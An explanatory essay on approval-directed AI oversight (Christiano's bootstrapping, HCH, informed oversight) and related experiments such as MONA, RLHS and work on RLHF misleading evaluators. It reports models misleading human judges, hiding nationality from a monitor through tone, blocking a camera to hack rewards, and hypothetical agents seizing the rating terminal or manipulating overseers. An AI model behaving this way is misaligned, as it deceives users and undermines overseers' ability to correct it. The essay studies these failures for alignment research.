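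The helpers can also multiply the operator's work, since B may challenge any of their actions and each challenge means another call to her. Suppose a review uses ten helper actions and B challenges one in twenty. Each review then leads to half a further review on average, so the expected total, including the first, is two (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ...). With forty helper actions, each review leads to two more on average, and the operator can never expect to finish. She can rely heavily on helpers only once B rarely finds reason to object to their actions.

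Christiano's demanding standard for success was that an approval-directed agent should be able to do any task that people can automate, at not much more than the usual cost of automating it, and in a way that the operator is happy with. For example, if developers could train a system that would design a rocket to make more paperclips, they should also be able to get a rocket from the approval-directed version, without side effects that the operator would object to.

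### Explicability, efficacy and soundness

Christiano's scheme depended on three hopes. The first, which he called explicability, was that an AI system would be nearly as good at explaining its choices as at making them. An explanation may take longer than the choice, but it must be rigorous enough for someone to use it to tell right actions from wrong ones. In the stricter version, the system must be able to learn good behaviour from feedback on its explanations alone. This could fail for a drone whose developers train its autopilot by rewarding good flights, because the autopilot may fly very well without being able to explain why it made a particular correction. The operator would then have to choose between a worse drone that can explain its corrections and a better one whose corrections must be taken on trust.

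Efficacy requires the operator, with her helpers, to judge a proposal as well as if she were as smart as they are. Christiano wanted more than the trivial sense in which a person with an AI system is as smart as the system because she can do whatever it can. The operator and her helpers have to learn to evaluate explanations without any outside signal of who was right, since all the direction must come from the operator's own choices. If efficacy fails, A can give a good explanation and the operator will still be unable to judge it, just as someone can win chess games by copying a strong program's moves and have no idea whether its last sacrifice was sound.

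Explicability and efficacy are easy to achieve when results are easy to see, because the operator can let the system do the job and score the outcome. They become hard to achieve when she can't tell whether the job succeeded, when the job takes years, or when a trial would let the system interfere with the scoring.

The remaining condition, soundness, requires that A cannot learn to find useless actions that withstand criticism. A proposal might influence the operator merely because she looks at it. Christiano distinguished attacks she can recover from, such as a deception that B or another agent rebuts, from attacks she cannot, such as a threat, or a break-in that makes her computer register approval before B can respond. She can run the procedure to discover which attacks are possible and then fix the weakness, but this does not work for failures so serious that even a few are too many.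 If soundness fails, good explanations and capable helpers no longer matter, because A can raise its score without behaving better.

An earlier version of the scheme included a guard against this, which Christiano called a watchdog. A filtering algorithm C, slightly less intelligent than A or B, would screen everything they produced before the operator saw it. The operator could then learn something from C's limitations about what could get past it. Christiano withdrew the idea when he noticed that A and B might implicitly communicate with C. In that case the operator could learn little from C's limitations, and B or a new approval-directed agent could do the screening just as well. He added that the mistake might be a bad omen of further surprises.

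He then relied mostly on gradual progress. By the time people face A, they will have dealt with many systems only very slightly weaker, and during a review each person can consult other systems about as strong as A. He was unsure how well this defence would hold once the systems were much more intelligent than their users. He also suggested rating the steps of a system's thinking as well as its actions. An operator who could see that a process was searching for flaws in her software could then disapprove of the search before it found any.

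### A week of real reflection

Real people have to provide the scores in the A/B procedure, so "relatively short (e.g. week-long) interactions" with AI systems replace Hugh's imagined long reflection. Christiano allowed for such interactions in the 2015 essay on Arbital.

A week is a very long time to spend on one rating. If Arthur makes a thousand decisions a day and one person spends a week reviewing each hundredth decision, ten reviews begin every day and seventy people are reviewing at any time. B's role is partly to reduce this number by sending the operator only the proposals it expects her to reject. That gives B some influence over which judgments enter the training data.

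People also make mistakes when they actually reflect. A definition can stipulate that Hugh understands the situation, but a reviewer who misreads a page may still have it wrong days later, and Arthur will learn to predict the mistaken rating as readily as a correct one. But the developers can examine what the reviewer did, ask a colleague to repeat the review, and change the procedure if the two disagree.

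### HCH

HCH is the endless version of Hugh consulting Arthur, in which Hugh consults a machine that imitates Hugh consulting that same machine. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, suggested the name, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". HCH is the limit of bootstrapping if the assistants imitate Hugh perfectly.

Richard Kennaway, a commenter on the version that paulfchristiano republished in 2018, couldn't see how such an arrangement would ever produce an answer. If Hugh passes his question to the machine, then so does the copy of Hugh inside it, and so on forever. Vaniver replied that Hugh should answer whatever he can and divide the rest. For example, if Hugh can't prove a conjecture but sees that he could do it with three lemmas, he sends each lemma to a copy. The copy working on the first lemma may need three smaller ones. Further down, a copy sees a proof at once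 and sends it back up. The same lemma might turn up thousands of times in different branches, and a new copy would prove it each time.

Kennaway objected that the result is only what Hugh would have reached without the machine, at best sooner. But reaching it sooner would be very useful for an overseer, because Hugh could give a rating that would otherwise take him years of work. This benefit depends on whether hard judgments can be divided into pieces that one person can handle in one sitting. Proofs can be divided this way more obviously than questions about what Hugh wants.

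Another commenter, Rafael Harth, pointed out that HCH is a family of arrangements, one for each choice of human and of how long each copy gets to think. The time a human spends waiting for an answer also must not count toward that limit. Different choices define different overseers, so "what HCH would approve of" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the human and the thinking time.

Christiano also described versions that people could build. In one, an algorithm predicts what a human would say after consulting that same algorithm. In another, which he called max-HCH, a reinforcement learning algorithm gives whichever answer a human would score highest after consulting max-HCH. A third uses the estimates of a betting market. None can be more capable than the algorithm or traders behind it. Christiano's intuition was that max-HCH could probably match the ability of its algorithm.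 He was more doubtful about the other two, which he originally called "much dicier", and by 2018 he thought they probably could not match the ability of the algorithm or traders behind them.

Bootstrapping by approval leads to max-HCH because Arthur picks the reply that Hugh would rate highest, rather than the one Hugh would have written. When Hugh asks about the insurance policy, an imitating assistant points out the clause on page 31 only if Hugh could have found it. An approval-seeking assistant may find a clause that Hugh would have missed, but it may also find a false reply that he would like better than the truth. Christiano recognized that a more guarded human makes the system more likely to reflect that human's interests but also less capable. He said he didn't know whether a prudent person could have both.

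Paul Christiano's early wording, posted on Arbital, contains a comparison that he left out of the 2018 version. He thought a system that maximizes the score HCH itself would give was much more likely to choose good actions than max-HCH. He called such a system essentially abstract approval-direction, the idea behind V(a). Developers cannot train it by conventional methods because nobody can obtain HCH's scores. They can train a system on the scores of a real person with real assistants, but Christiano had less confidence in that overseer.

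### Informed oversight

Assistants are also meant to solve the informed oversight problem by telling Hugh whatever Arthur knows, such as where the diamond is. In one of Christiano's examples of the problem, an agent has to produce original art. The overseer can't tell whether a painting is original just by looking at it, because the painting doesn't show what the agent copied. If the agent consulted other pictures in an external memory while it worked, the overseer can check which ones. But if it absorbed them during training, they may be stored only as patterns in its weights, the numbers that a neural network adjusts as it learns. Christiano thought the overseer would then need new techniques to extract the information.

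Wei Dai did not see why this was important and asked for a case with higher stakes. Christiano described an agent that protects its owner from attack. The owner gives it a high reward whenever it looks as if no attack has taken place. The agent therefore searches for actions that will convince the owner there was no attack, such as disabling whatever would have revealed one.

Dai then asked why the overseer couldn't give a low rating to any action whose rationale she didn't understand. This would limit the agent to the overseer's level, but both could improve later as she gained more assistants. Christiano replied that some actions work well for reasons that are very hard to discover. For example, doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieves pain. An overseer who rejects all such actions loses their benefits. By the time her assistants can explain them, the agent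 will have found others that are even harder to explain, and a rival's system that uses whatever works, explained or not, will be ahead.

Dai also suggested that the agent attach an explanation to each proposal. Christiano answered that the overseer sometimes needs an opponent like B to tell her why an action is bad. Some of what an agent knows also comes from complicated regularities in its training data, and no short hint would convey it. Christiano thought that letting the overseer approve of an action because she could see that it had worked would bring back the original problem, because the agent might know that the action only appeared to work.

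He also doubted that anyone could apply Dai's rule. Every action has some consequences that the overseer understands and many that she doesn't, so she has no fully understood actions to accept. This reply is stronger than the one about rivals, because a cautious developer might accept a weaker agent for the sake of safety but still couldn't tell clearly from the rule what to reject.

Dai's next suggestion was that the overseer could ask how much she would approve of the action if she had thought of it herself. She would sometimes approve of something with bad consequences she hadn't foreseen, but people already do that when they make their own decisions. Christiano thought the cases differed because people who work out a sophisticated plan usually know why it works, unless they were lucky or found it through a very powerful search. Training is such a search, since it repeatedly adjusts the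 agent towards whatever earns a high rating.

Dai noticed that the distinction is less clear than this suggests, since people often do things simply because similar things have worked before. Christiano agreed that an overseer needs such reasoning, and that it introduces the danger even if she never waits to see an action's results.

Dai and Christiano had also been discussing different overseers. Dai meant the Hugh of the 2014 essay, who approves of an action only if he himself can anticipate its good consequences. Christiano was describing the overseer that his later training method needed. She has to know whatever the agent knows, so that the agent has a reason to use all its knowledge on her behalf. Christiano attributed the confusion to equivocation between several proposals.

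### The definition of 2025

Google DeepMind's researchers made informed oversight a principle of their safety plan. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, they reason that people could rule out misalignment if they knew everything the AI knew when it produced an output and always judged correctly whether to endorse that output. This knowledge includes what the AI cannot put into words, such as a factor that researchers could detect only in its internal activity. The researchers leave out what the AI had no way of knowing, so if it jokes about death to a user who is, unknown to it, at a funeral, they class the harm as a mistake, not misalignment.

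They use "amplified oversight" for a more modest aim that applies to one output at a time. The human's feedback should be as good as it would be if that human understood all the reasons for the output and "had unlimited ability to reflect on the correct decision". Christiano in 2015 asked only that the human have the AI's knowledge, and the new definition adds unlimited reflection. This reflection is again imaginary, but it is now a standard for the ratings that people actually give with the help of AI assistants.

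The researchers illustrate the method with an AI-written legal contract several thousand pages long. Expert lawyers would need a very long time to check it, but a second AI, trained to find flaws, can direct them to a few lines that they can judge quickly. The second AI plays the role of B in Christiano's procedure and has the same weakness, since the lawyers learn only about flaws that it finds and can explain.

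### Human judges with and without help

A 2024 experiment, though run on models that are now old, shows that approval can rise without correctness when overseers have little time and no assistant. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people three to ten minutes to judge a model's answers to reading-comprehension questions and programming tasks. After the researchers trained the models on human approval, evaluators accepted their answers more often, but the models were no better at the tasks. The rate at which evaluators accepted wrong answers rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programs.

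Help from a critic or an opponent has had mixed results. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* reviews a trial in which people with model-written critiques caught more bugs in code than people without them. Debate, where two sides argue before a judge, has done less well. In two trials, judges answered questions about a text after seeing only short quotations from it, and arguments from human debaters did not significantly improve their accuracy. In a later trial, strong human debaters did help, but OpenAI's GPT-4 did not. When people who had never programmed judged debates between models about code, the results were mostly negative.

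What the assistant shows the judge seems to matter a great deal. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested how well an AI fact-checker and people recruited online could judge the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The fact-checker judged 87.7 per cent of them correctly, and the people 75.1 per cent. The researchers ran the fact-checker fifty times on each sentence and treated the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62 per cent or lower, it was right 60.5 per cent of the time, while a majority vote of the people was right 71.3 per cent of the time. Leaving those sentences to people and the rest to the fact-checker raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent.

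The researchers then tried nine ways of letting the fact-checker help people with the hard sentences, even though it was worse at them than the people were. Only one significantly improved accuracy. It showed people search results and quotations from web pages but hid the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict. People who saw this evidence were right 79.3 per cent of the time when the hidden verdict was correct, compared with 71.3 per cent without help, and they did no worse than unassisted people when the verdict was wrong. People who saw the reasoning and verdict were right 86 per cent of the time when the fact-checker was right, but did worse than unassisted people when it was wrong. A form of debate, with one set of arguments for each verdict, made no significant difference.

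With the evidence and a majority vote, the combined system reached 91.3 per cent. Some of this gain may have come from practice, since people from the earlier rounds could take part again. In a further round, unassisted people scored 82.7 per cent on the full set, up from 75.1, and seeing the evidence no longer gave people a significant advantage. Seeing the fact-checker's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made people less accurate than having no help.

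This casts some doubt on bootstrapping, which assumes that Hugh oversees better with an assistant than alone. Jain and colleagues found that whether an assistant helped depended on how much it told people and how good they already were. But the sentences in their study have answers that someone can look up, and, unlike Arthur, their assistant didn't learn from the ratings of the people it was helping.

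Arthur will also have to help with questions that have no answer to look up. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests models on one such question, which of two AI safety research proposals is better. Experienced researchers scored proposals written by a model, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five and about which the researchers felt strongly confident. The best model in the August 2026 results, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' favourite 60 per cent of the time. The team estimates that other human researchers would do so 77 per cent of the time. With so few pairs, almost all the models' scores were too close to 50 per cent to distinguish from guessing.

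An operator who had to rate a research plan would therefore get little help from these models if she only asked them which plan was better. They might still help her by finding an error or a relevant paper, but the benchmark doesn't measure that kind of help.

The human scores also changed. Before the discussions, the estimated agreement between researchers was 53 per cent, hardly better than chance. Afterwards, it was 68 per cent among the judgments they held with strong confidence. Some disagreements were about how well a technique would work, and further thought might not have settled those. Others arose because somebody had misread the proposal. A commenter on *TASTE* doubted that the participants had the resources to form "a considered opinion". If the commenter was right, a system trained on their first scores would have learned to predict, among other things, mistakes caused by reading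 too fast.

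## Approval of an action for its expected consequences

Hugh needs a standard for his ratings, however long he thinks and whoever helps him. In the 2014 essay on Arbital, Christiano says Hugh should give higher ratings to actions he expects to have better consequences. But if Hugh cares about consequences and Arthur follows his ratings, it may seem simpler to give Arthur the goal of producing the consequences Hugh wants.

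The two designs can choose different actions when Hugh and Arthur make different predictions. Suppose Arthur is choosing between two chess moves, a sacrifice that it calculates would win 90 per cent of the time and a quiet move that would win 60 per cent. Hugh, a weaker player, puts the chances at 20 and 55 per cent. A goal-directed Arthur would play the sacrifice, while an approval-directed Arthur would predict ratings of 0.2 and 0.55 from Hugh and play the quiet move. Christiano acknowledged this drawback, since a good chess program should play moves that are good, whatever Hugh thinks of them.

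Now suppose Hugh finds out how the game would end before he rates a move, and gives 1 to a move that wins and 0 to one that loses. Arthur expects a rating of 0.9 for the sacrifice and 0.6 for the quiet move, so it sacrifices, just as the goal-directed version would. Hugh gives a foresight rating before he knows the results, and a hindsight rating after he has seen some or all of them. With complete hindsight, approval of an action and success at a goal can be equivalent.

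### The bridge

In simple cases, Christiano lets Hugh pick the best action, rate it 1 and rate everything else 0. If Arthur could predict these ratings perfectly, they would be enough, and Arthur would in effect be following Hugh's instructions. Arthur usually can't predict them perfectly, so the size of the ratings matters as well as their order.

Christiano's example is a bridge that Arthur could drive across. Arthur thinks the bridge has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing, and that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. With all-or-nothing ratings, Hugh gives driving 1 if the bridge is sound and 0 if it isn't, and does the reverse for waiting. Arthur is 99 per cent sure that driving is the right answer, so it drives, without considering how much worse a collapse would be than a delay.

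One remedy is to make the ratings reflect the stakes. Christiano gives no figures, but Hugh might rate a safe crossing 1, a collapse 0, and waiting 0.995 whether or not the bridge is safe.

| Hugh's method | Action | Rating if the bridge holds | Rating if it collapses | Arthur's expected rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | Drive | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| All or nothing | Wait | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
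| By the stakes | Drive | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| By the stakes | Wait | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.995 |

Arthur now waits. Hugh counts the delay as a loss of 0.005 and a collapse as a loss of 1, so he treats a collapse as 200 times as bad as the delay. Arthur will therefore drive only if the risk of collapse is below half a per cent.

Christiano's other remedy is for Hugh to rate the action based on what Arthur knew. Even if Hugh knows that the bridge is sound, he gives driving a low rating because Arthur didn't know that, and he gives waiting a rating of 1 because it was the best choice given Arthur's evidence.

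Under all-or-nothing ratings, Hugh's knowledge causes the trouble. If Hugh also thought the risk was 1 per cent, he would judge waiting best and rate it 1, and Arthur would wait. A better-informed overseer therefore makes Arthur more reckless. This doesn't happen when the ratings reflect the stakes. Hugh then rates driving 1 or 0 if he knows about the bridge and 0.99 if he doesn't, but Arthur expects 0.99 in both cases. All-or-nothing ratings did no harm in the diamond example only because opening any wrong box was equally bad.

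Christiano thought Hugh should probably use both remedies, and that this would be easier if Hugh understood what Arthur was thinking and which possibilities it was considering. Rating by the stakes means putting a value on each outcome. To rate by Arthur's evidence, Hugh has to find out what that evidence was and set aside anything else he knows, which people find hard once they have seen how things turned out.

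There is a further reason to combine them if Arthur learns from ratings of real crossings. If Arthur crosses fifty bridges like this one and Hugh rates each crossing 1 or 0 by its result, there is about a 60 per cent chance that none of the fifty collapses. In that case driving has an average rating of 1, which is higher than the 0.995 for waiting, and Arthur learns to drive. Hugh could instead rate every crossing 0.99, but only if he knows the risk. Arthur would then learn to wait even if no bridge collapsed.

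### Before or after the results

In 2014, Christiano left open whether Hugh should judge actions with foresight or hindsight. His rule refers to what Hugh expects, but he also allows Hugh hindsight, and in the version of Arthur that learns from examples, Hugh can rate an action long after Arthur takes it.

He was more explicit when he later discussed designing rewards for reinforcement learning. Someone who cares only about human happiness may still want an agent to help with basic science that will one day improve cancer treatment. Nobody can train an agent by waiting forty years for each reward, so the overseer has to predict the long-term consequences and judge how good they would be. The overseer's understanding of the long term will therefore limit the agent's.

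But Christiano also pointed out that the system can carry out an action first and show the overseer its short-term consequences. The overseer then rates the action partly in hindsight and partly in foresight. If Arthur puts Hugh on the dentist's cancellation list, Hugh can check the next morning whether the surgery has confirmed his place, and then predict how soon it will call.

Seeing only the early results of an action can make a judgment of it worse. In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026), models judged how much each of 2,849 actions contributed to progress in 167 attempts at long tasks. They first saw only the history up to the action, then also its immediate result, then more and more of what followed. Adding the immediate result moved an action by an average of 1.95 places in the ranking. In one attempt, an agent had to heat a mug. When the judge saw the immediate result of opening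 the microwave, its score for that step fell to 0.18, further from its final score than the one it gave with no hindsight. The score rose to 0.66 once the judge also saw the agent heat the mug, and to 0.76 when it saw the whole attempt.

### Comparing two actions

Ratings of long-term consequences are also very noisy. Christiano imagines an overseer who wants to know whether a cup of coffee is good for Alice. The overseer estimates how happy she will be in a year if she drinks it and if she doesn't, then subtracts the second estimate from the first. If each estimate is typically off by 5 points out of 100, and the errors are independent, the difference will typically be off by about 7, which is too much for the overseer to detect any effect of the coffee.

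Christiano suggested that the overseer compare actions directly. The function C(a, a') is positive if a is better than a' and negative if it is worse, and its size is how much better or worse. Swapping the actions only changes the sign, so C(a, a') = −C(a', a). An overseer who compares drinking the coffee with not drinking it can see that the choice hardly matters. Christiano hoped that the errors in such comparisons would be small when the real difference was small.

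To turn comparisons into behaviour, he sets up a game between two agents. One proposes a and receives C(a, a'), and the other proposes a' and receives C(a', a), so whatever one gains the other loses. This works even if Hugh's preferences are inconsistent. Suppose Hugh prefers Thursday to Friday, Friday to Monday and Monday to Thursday, all by the same amount, and prefers any of them to lying to the receptionist. An agent that always proposed Friday would lose to one that proposed Thursday, and the other two days can be beaten in the same way. At the equilibrium, where neither agent can do better by changing its strategy, both propose each day a third of the time and never propose the lie. Hugh can at least be sure that the agent won't do anything clearly worse than another option it could think of.

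Hindsight is harder to use when Hugh compares two actions, because the system can carry out at most one of them. If Arthur books Thursday, Hugh sees how that turns out but has to imagine what would have happened on the cancellation list. Christiano expected this guesswork to add noise, though of a kind that reinforcement learning already has to handle.

The size of C also needs a unit, for much the same reason that ratings on the bridge had to reflect the stakes. Suppose Arthur is unsure what Hugh values, and measures C by how many dollars would make up for taking the worse action. Arthur is 99 per cent sure that Hugh prefers a by $10, but there is a 1 per cent chance that Hugh now regards money as nearly worthless and would need $10,000 to make up for not taking a'. The expected advantage of a is $9.90 and that of a' is $100, so Arthur takes a'. The unlikely case determines his choice only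 because dollars are worth so little to Hugh in that case. Christiano warned that many units can cause this problem. He proposed one whose value would vary less, such as a minute of the user's time plus a thousandth of their daily income, and hoped that a wide range of units would lead to sensible behaviour.

### Approving of a footstep

In 2014, a commenter objected that Christiano had only moved the difficulty, because people approve of an action in a particular situation, as a way of achieving something, and not of the action as such. If Arthur asks to move its foot a little to the left, Hugh can think about it for hours and have no opinion, even if the step is the first of several towards releasing a deadly nanovirus. The commenter argued that Arthur will act aimlessly unless Hugh has goals and Arthur models them.

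Christiano agreed that Hugh has to work out how well each action serves his goals, and that Arthur has to predict Hugh's conclusion, or at least generalize from earlier judgments. He intended to move the complexity of human values into those predictions. He thought the idea could apply to actions of any size, down to the individual bits a program sends to a motor.

This answers the charge that approval-direction does away with goals, because Hugh still has them. It helps less with rating the footstep. To judge its expected consequences, Hugh has to know what Arthur will do next, and Christiano's rule doesn't specify whether Hugh should assume that Arthur will continue or that Hugh will take over. Ordinary preference data has the same problem. According to *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), human feedback on a model's reasoning implicitly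 depends on how people expect the reasoning to continue and on the alternatives they have in mind.

Another commenter found it odd that an agent could serve Hugh's preferences about outcomes better by learning which actions he prefers than by learning which outcomes he prefers. Christiano accepted that Arthur learns a transformed version of what Hugh wants. He compared this to a Go program that learns to predict human players' moves rather than inferring what the players value and pursuing it. He noted that, on the conventional view, inferring values is harder but produces behaviour that carries over better to new situations. He thought approval was a somewhat different case, and left the comparison open.

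### Approval without observed results

Google DeepMind's paper *MONA*, which cites the 2014 essay as having a similar aim, turns ratings based on foresight into a training method. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns to maximize the immediate reward plus all later rewards. A MONA agent learns to maximize only the immediate reward plus the overseer's approval of each action, and the overseer must not base that approval on what happened next.

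The researchers wanted to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward through an unwanted strategy whose steps increase the reward only in combination. They trained agents both ways, with the same rewards, in three settings. The first two used Gemini 1.5 Flash, which is now an old language model.

- **Writing tests.** The model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, and its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. With MONA, it earned less reward but wrote better programs.
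- **Judging loans.** The model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it on the basis of the rewritten text. In the artificial data, the applicant's cash flow indicated the right decision 70 per cent of the time and nationality always did. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through its tone. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality almost never penalized it. With MONA, its decisions did not depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as it could without that information.
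- **Blocking a camera.** An agent in a small grid earned a reward for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it saw a box go in, but the agent could block the camera's view and push in two boxes.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives figures for the third setting from results that Google DeepMind released. Agents with ordinary training exploited the camera 91.5 per cent of the time and did the task as intended 7.7 per cent of the time. With MONA, the figures were 0 and 99.9 per cent.

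The loan setting provides less evidence about approval than it first appears. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so the model was rewarded for mentioning nationality, and the results hardly changed. The results depended on keeping later rewards from influencing the rewriting step, and the overseer's foresight seems to have contributed little.

A further loan experiment tested hindsight directly by basing approval of the rewritten application on the loan decision that a frozen model then made from it. The agent still optimized only one step, but it learned to describe applicants in a tone that led the frozen model to decide by nationality. Reward hacking returned because approval now depended on results.

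The researchers list six ways to construct approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe.

| How the overseer arrives at a rating | What the agent can gain from |
|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves | Steps that would help the overseer |
| Predicts how useful the step is if the agent continues | Steps whose use the overseer can see |
| Relies on a stronger predictor, such as a betting market | Also hacks that the predictor foresees and the overseer does not |
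| Finishes the task themselves, in a simulator or in reality, and scores the result | Also steps that nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| Has the agent finish the task in a simulator | Any strategy that works in the simulator |
| Has the agent finish the task in reality | Anything that ordinary reinforcement learning rewards |

Christiano's advice to rate by expected consequences fits the first two rows, and complete hindsight about what Arthur did fits the last. His mixed version, where the overseer sees the short-term results and predicts the rest, would break MONA's rule against using observed consequences. The first two rows also give Hugh two ways to rate the footstep, by whether it would help if he took over from there or by whether it would help if Arthur carried on. The researchers expect the second to be better in many cases, because evaluating a plan is easier than making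 one and carrying it out.

Even the most restrictive version can produce an agent that outperforms its overseer. The researchers prove that if the overseer correctly predicts how well they would do after each action, an agent that always takes the action with the highest total of reward and approval does at least as well as the overseer would have done alone. In chess, Arthur would always choose the move that leads to the position Hugh would do best from. Hugh's estimate of 20 per cent for the sacrifice might be accurate, because he would probably mishandle the attack. Arthur would still reject the sacrifice, even though it could have won with it. The researchers accept a similar limitation. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, once played a move that baffled experts and turned out to be brilliant. The researchers think a MONA agent would hardly ever learn such a move.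 They saw MONA as preparation for much more capable systems and did not recommend it for those of 2025.

An overseer's foresight is rarely as good as in the camera experiment, where the researchers calculated approval from an agent that already behaved as intended. When they added noise to the approval, agents could still do well without hacking, though some had to look more than one step ahead. Heath instead took approval from simple classifiers trained to tell intended behaviour from hacking. The best run had no hacking, but the agent did the task as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. It had at most a few thousand steps of training, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and an agent that usually fails at the task has little opportunity to hack. The result leaves open whether learned approval would stay safe in an agent that could do the task.

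### Ratings after simulated results

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue for having people rate an AI in hindsight, because their foresight may depend on what the AI has just told them. Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and a chatbot falsely tells them that a certain model has it. If the purchase is worth 1 to them when the claim is true and −1 when it is false, and they are 95 per cent convinced, they expect a value of 0.9 and give the chatbot a good rating, although the real value is −1. Training on such ratings teaches the chatbot to raise people's expectations.

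In this method, a model simulates what the customer does next and what results, and the rating comes afterward. Foresight and hindsight value use the same preferences but different estimates of how likely each outcome is. Foresight value takes these estimates from the customer's beliefs after the conversation, while hindsight value takes them from a world model that isn't given the conversation. The chatbot therefore can't change the predicted outcome by describing the television differently, and can gain only by leading the customer to a better decision.

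The researchers tested this in a simulated shop, with further experiments on restaurants and online courses. The chatbot could see the price and eight features of three products, and the customer had to ask about them. A customer who bought nothing scored 0, and one whose purchase lacked the required feature scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so a customer who paid $1,250 when the cheapest was $1,000 scored 0.8. A large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated the outcomes and gave the ratings, producing 10,000 comparisons for training.

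With immediate ratings, the small model Llama-2-7b reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the customers' average score for their purchases fell to −0.71. When the judge first learned whether the product met the customer's requirement, satisfaction was 0.41, but the purchases scored 0.18. The method still worked when Llama-2-7b simulated the outcomes itself, though the purchases scored slightly lower, at 0.12.

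The team then had 200 people shop in ten scenarios with chatbots based on Llama-3-8b. Each participant rated the chatbot after deciding what to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product had the feature they needed, rated the chatbot again, and chose whether to keep the product.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
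| Rating after the result, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Score for the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

People liked the two chatbots about equally before they knew the results. They could tell which one had served them better only after they learned the results. However, the ratings used in training all came from a language model.

Liang and colleagues also prove a bound on the error that remains when a judge has limited hindsight. If future rewards are discounted by a factor γ at each step and vary by at most D, then a judge with N steps of hindsight can misjudge the difference between two courses of action by at most γ^(N+1) D/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and D = 1, the error is at most about 1.1 after twenty steps and 0.05 after fifty, compared with a largest possible difference of 10. A television that fails just after the ratings are given could therefore still mislead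 the judge, and the bound helps little with decisions whose main effects come late.

The two experiments support different readings of the 2014 essay. *MONA* supports a reading in which Hugh rates an action by the consequences he expects, and RLHS supports one in which he rates it with hindsight. The RLHS method resembles the fourth row of the MONA table, since a simulated customer finishes the task and someone then scores the result. It also resembles the loan experiment where hacking came back, because in both an agent learned to steer whoever made the next decision. But the RLHS score rewarded steering the customer towards a suitable television, which the customer wanted, while the loan score rewarded steering the frozen model towards judging by nationality.

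Google DeepMind's researchers acknowledge that MONA cannot stop an agent from misleading its overseer in a single answer, which is the problem Liang and colleagues set out to solve. The DeepMind researchers would still use foresight for future systems with superhuman abilities, and would deal with misleading answers by helping the overseer to judge them. Foresight requires Hugh to recognise when Arthur is misleading him, while hindsight requires the results Hugh sees to be a fair measure of what he wants. If Arthur recommends a dentist, Hugh will know within a week whether the appointment took place, but he may need years to find out whether the filling was any good.

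## What the agent does when ratings can be wrong or influenced

Arthur may choose a bad dentist because Hugh misjudged the dentist, or because Arthur did something that changed Hugh's judgment. Everitt and Hutter (2019) distinguish these failures in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. They call it reward gaming when an agent exploits a mistake in how its rewards are calculated, and reward tampering when it interferes with the process that produces them. An agent that learns from a user's feedback can tamper by preventing the user from giving any, or by manipulating the user into giving feedback that raises its reward without helping them.

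Christiano claimed in 2014 that an approval-directed agent has no reason to tamper with its ratings, and he hoped that changing its internal workings would also stop it from gaming them. Under his original rule, Hugh never enters a rating, so Arthur has nothing to tamper with. The claim is harder to defend if Arthur learns from a real Hugh.

### Learning what Hugh will enter

The 2014 essay on Arbital describes such a version for a machine that can learn only from labelled examples. Arthur keeps a model of what it will observe and of approval[T](a), a number attached to each action a that it could take at time T. It then repeats a short cycle:

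1. Arthur takes the action with the highest expected approval[T](a).
2. The clock moves on one step, and Arthur records what its sensors show.
3. Hugh may enter a value for any action at any time, including actions that Arthur did not take.
4. Arthur updates its model.

Nobody tells Arthur what "approval" means. If it is clever enough, it works out that approval[T](a) is whatever number Hugh later enters. On Monday, it might expect that if Hugh enters any ratings, he will enter 0.6 for booking Thursday and 0.8 for joining the cancellation list. It therefore joins the list, though Hugh may not enter the numbers until Friday, or may never enter them.

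Christiano compared Arthur with AIXI, a theoretical agent that takes the actions it expects to bring the most reward over time. AIXI would seize the machine that issues its rewards if it could. He wrote that Arthur "will make no effort to manipulate these judgments". But he was less comfortable with this version than with the others and would not have used it where the stakes were high.

In December 2014, a commenter objected that Arthur looked just like AIXI with a planning horizon of one step, and might learn that approval is 1 for any action that takes over the terminal where Hugh enters his ratings. Christiano replied that such an agent would attempt a takeover only if it could succeed in a single step. The commenter pointed out that a single step can start a longer process. Arthur could launch a network attack that cut off Hugh's terminal at once, then eventually gained access and entered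 top ratings. Arthur might also discover a flaw in human psychology and use it on whoever was about to enter the next rating.

Christiano answered that an action can get a higher rating either because Hugh thinks it is good or because it changes Hugh. A one-step AIXI takes both effects into account, while Arthur considers only what Hugh thinks of the action. Suppose Hugh would normally rate action X 0.5 and action Y 0.6, but doing X makes him raise all his ratings by 0.2, to 0.7 and 0.8. The one-step AIXI does X, because doing X would get 0.7 and doing Y would get 0.6. Arthur does Y, because Hugh rates Y 0.1 higher than X whatever Arthur believes about Hugh's state.

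### NULL and HACK

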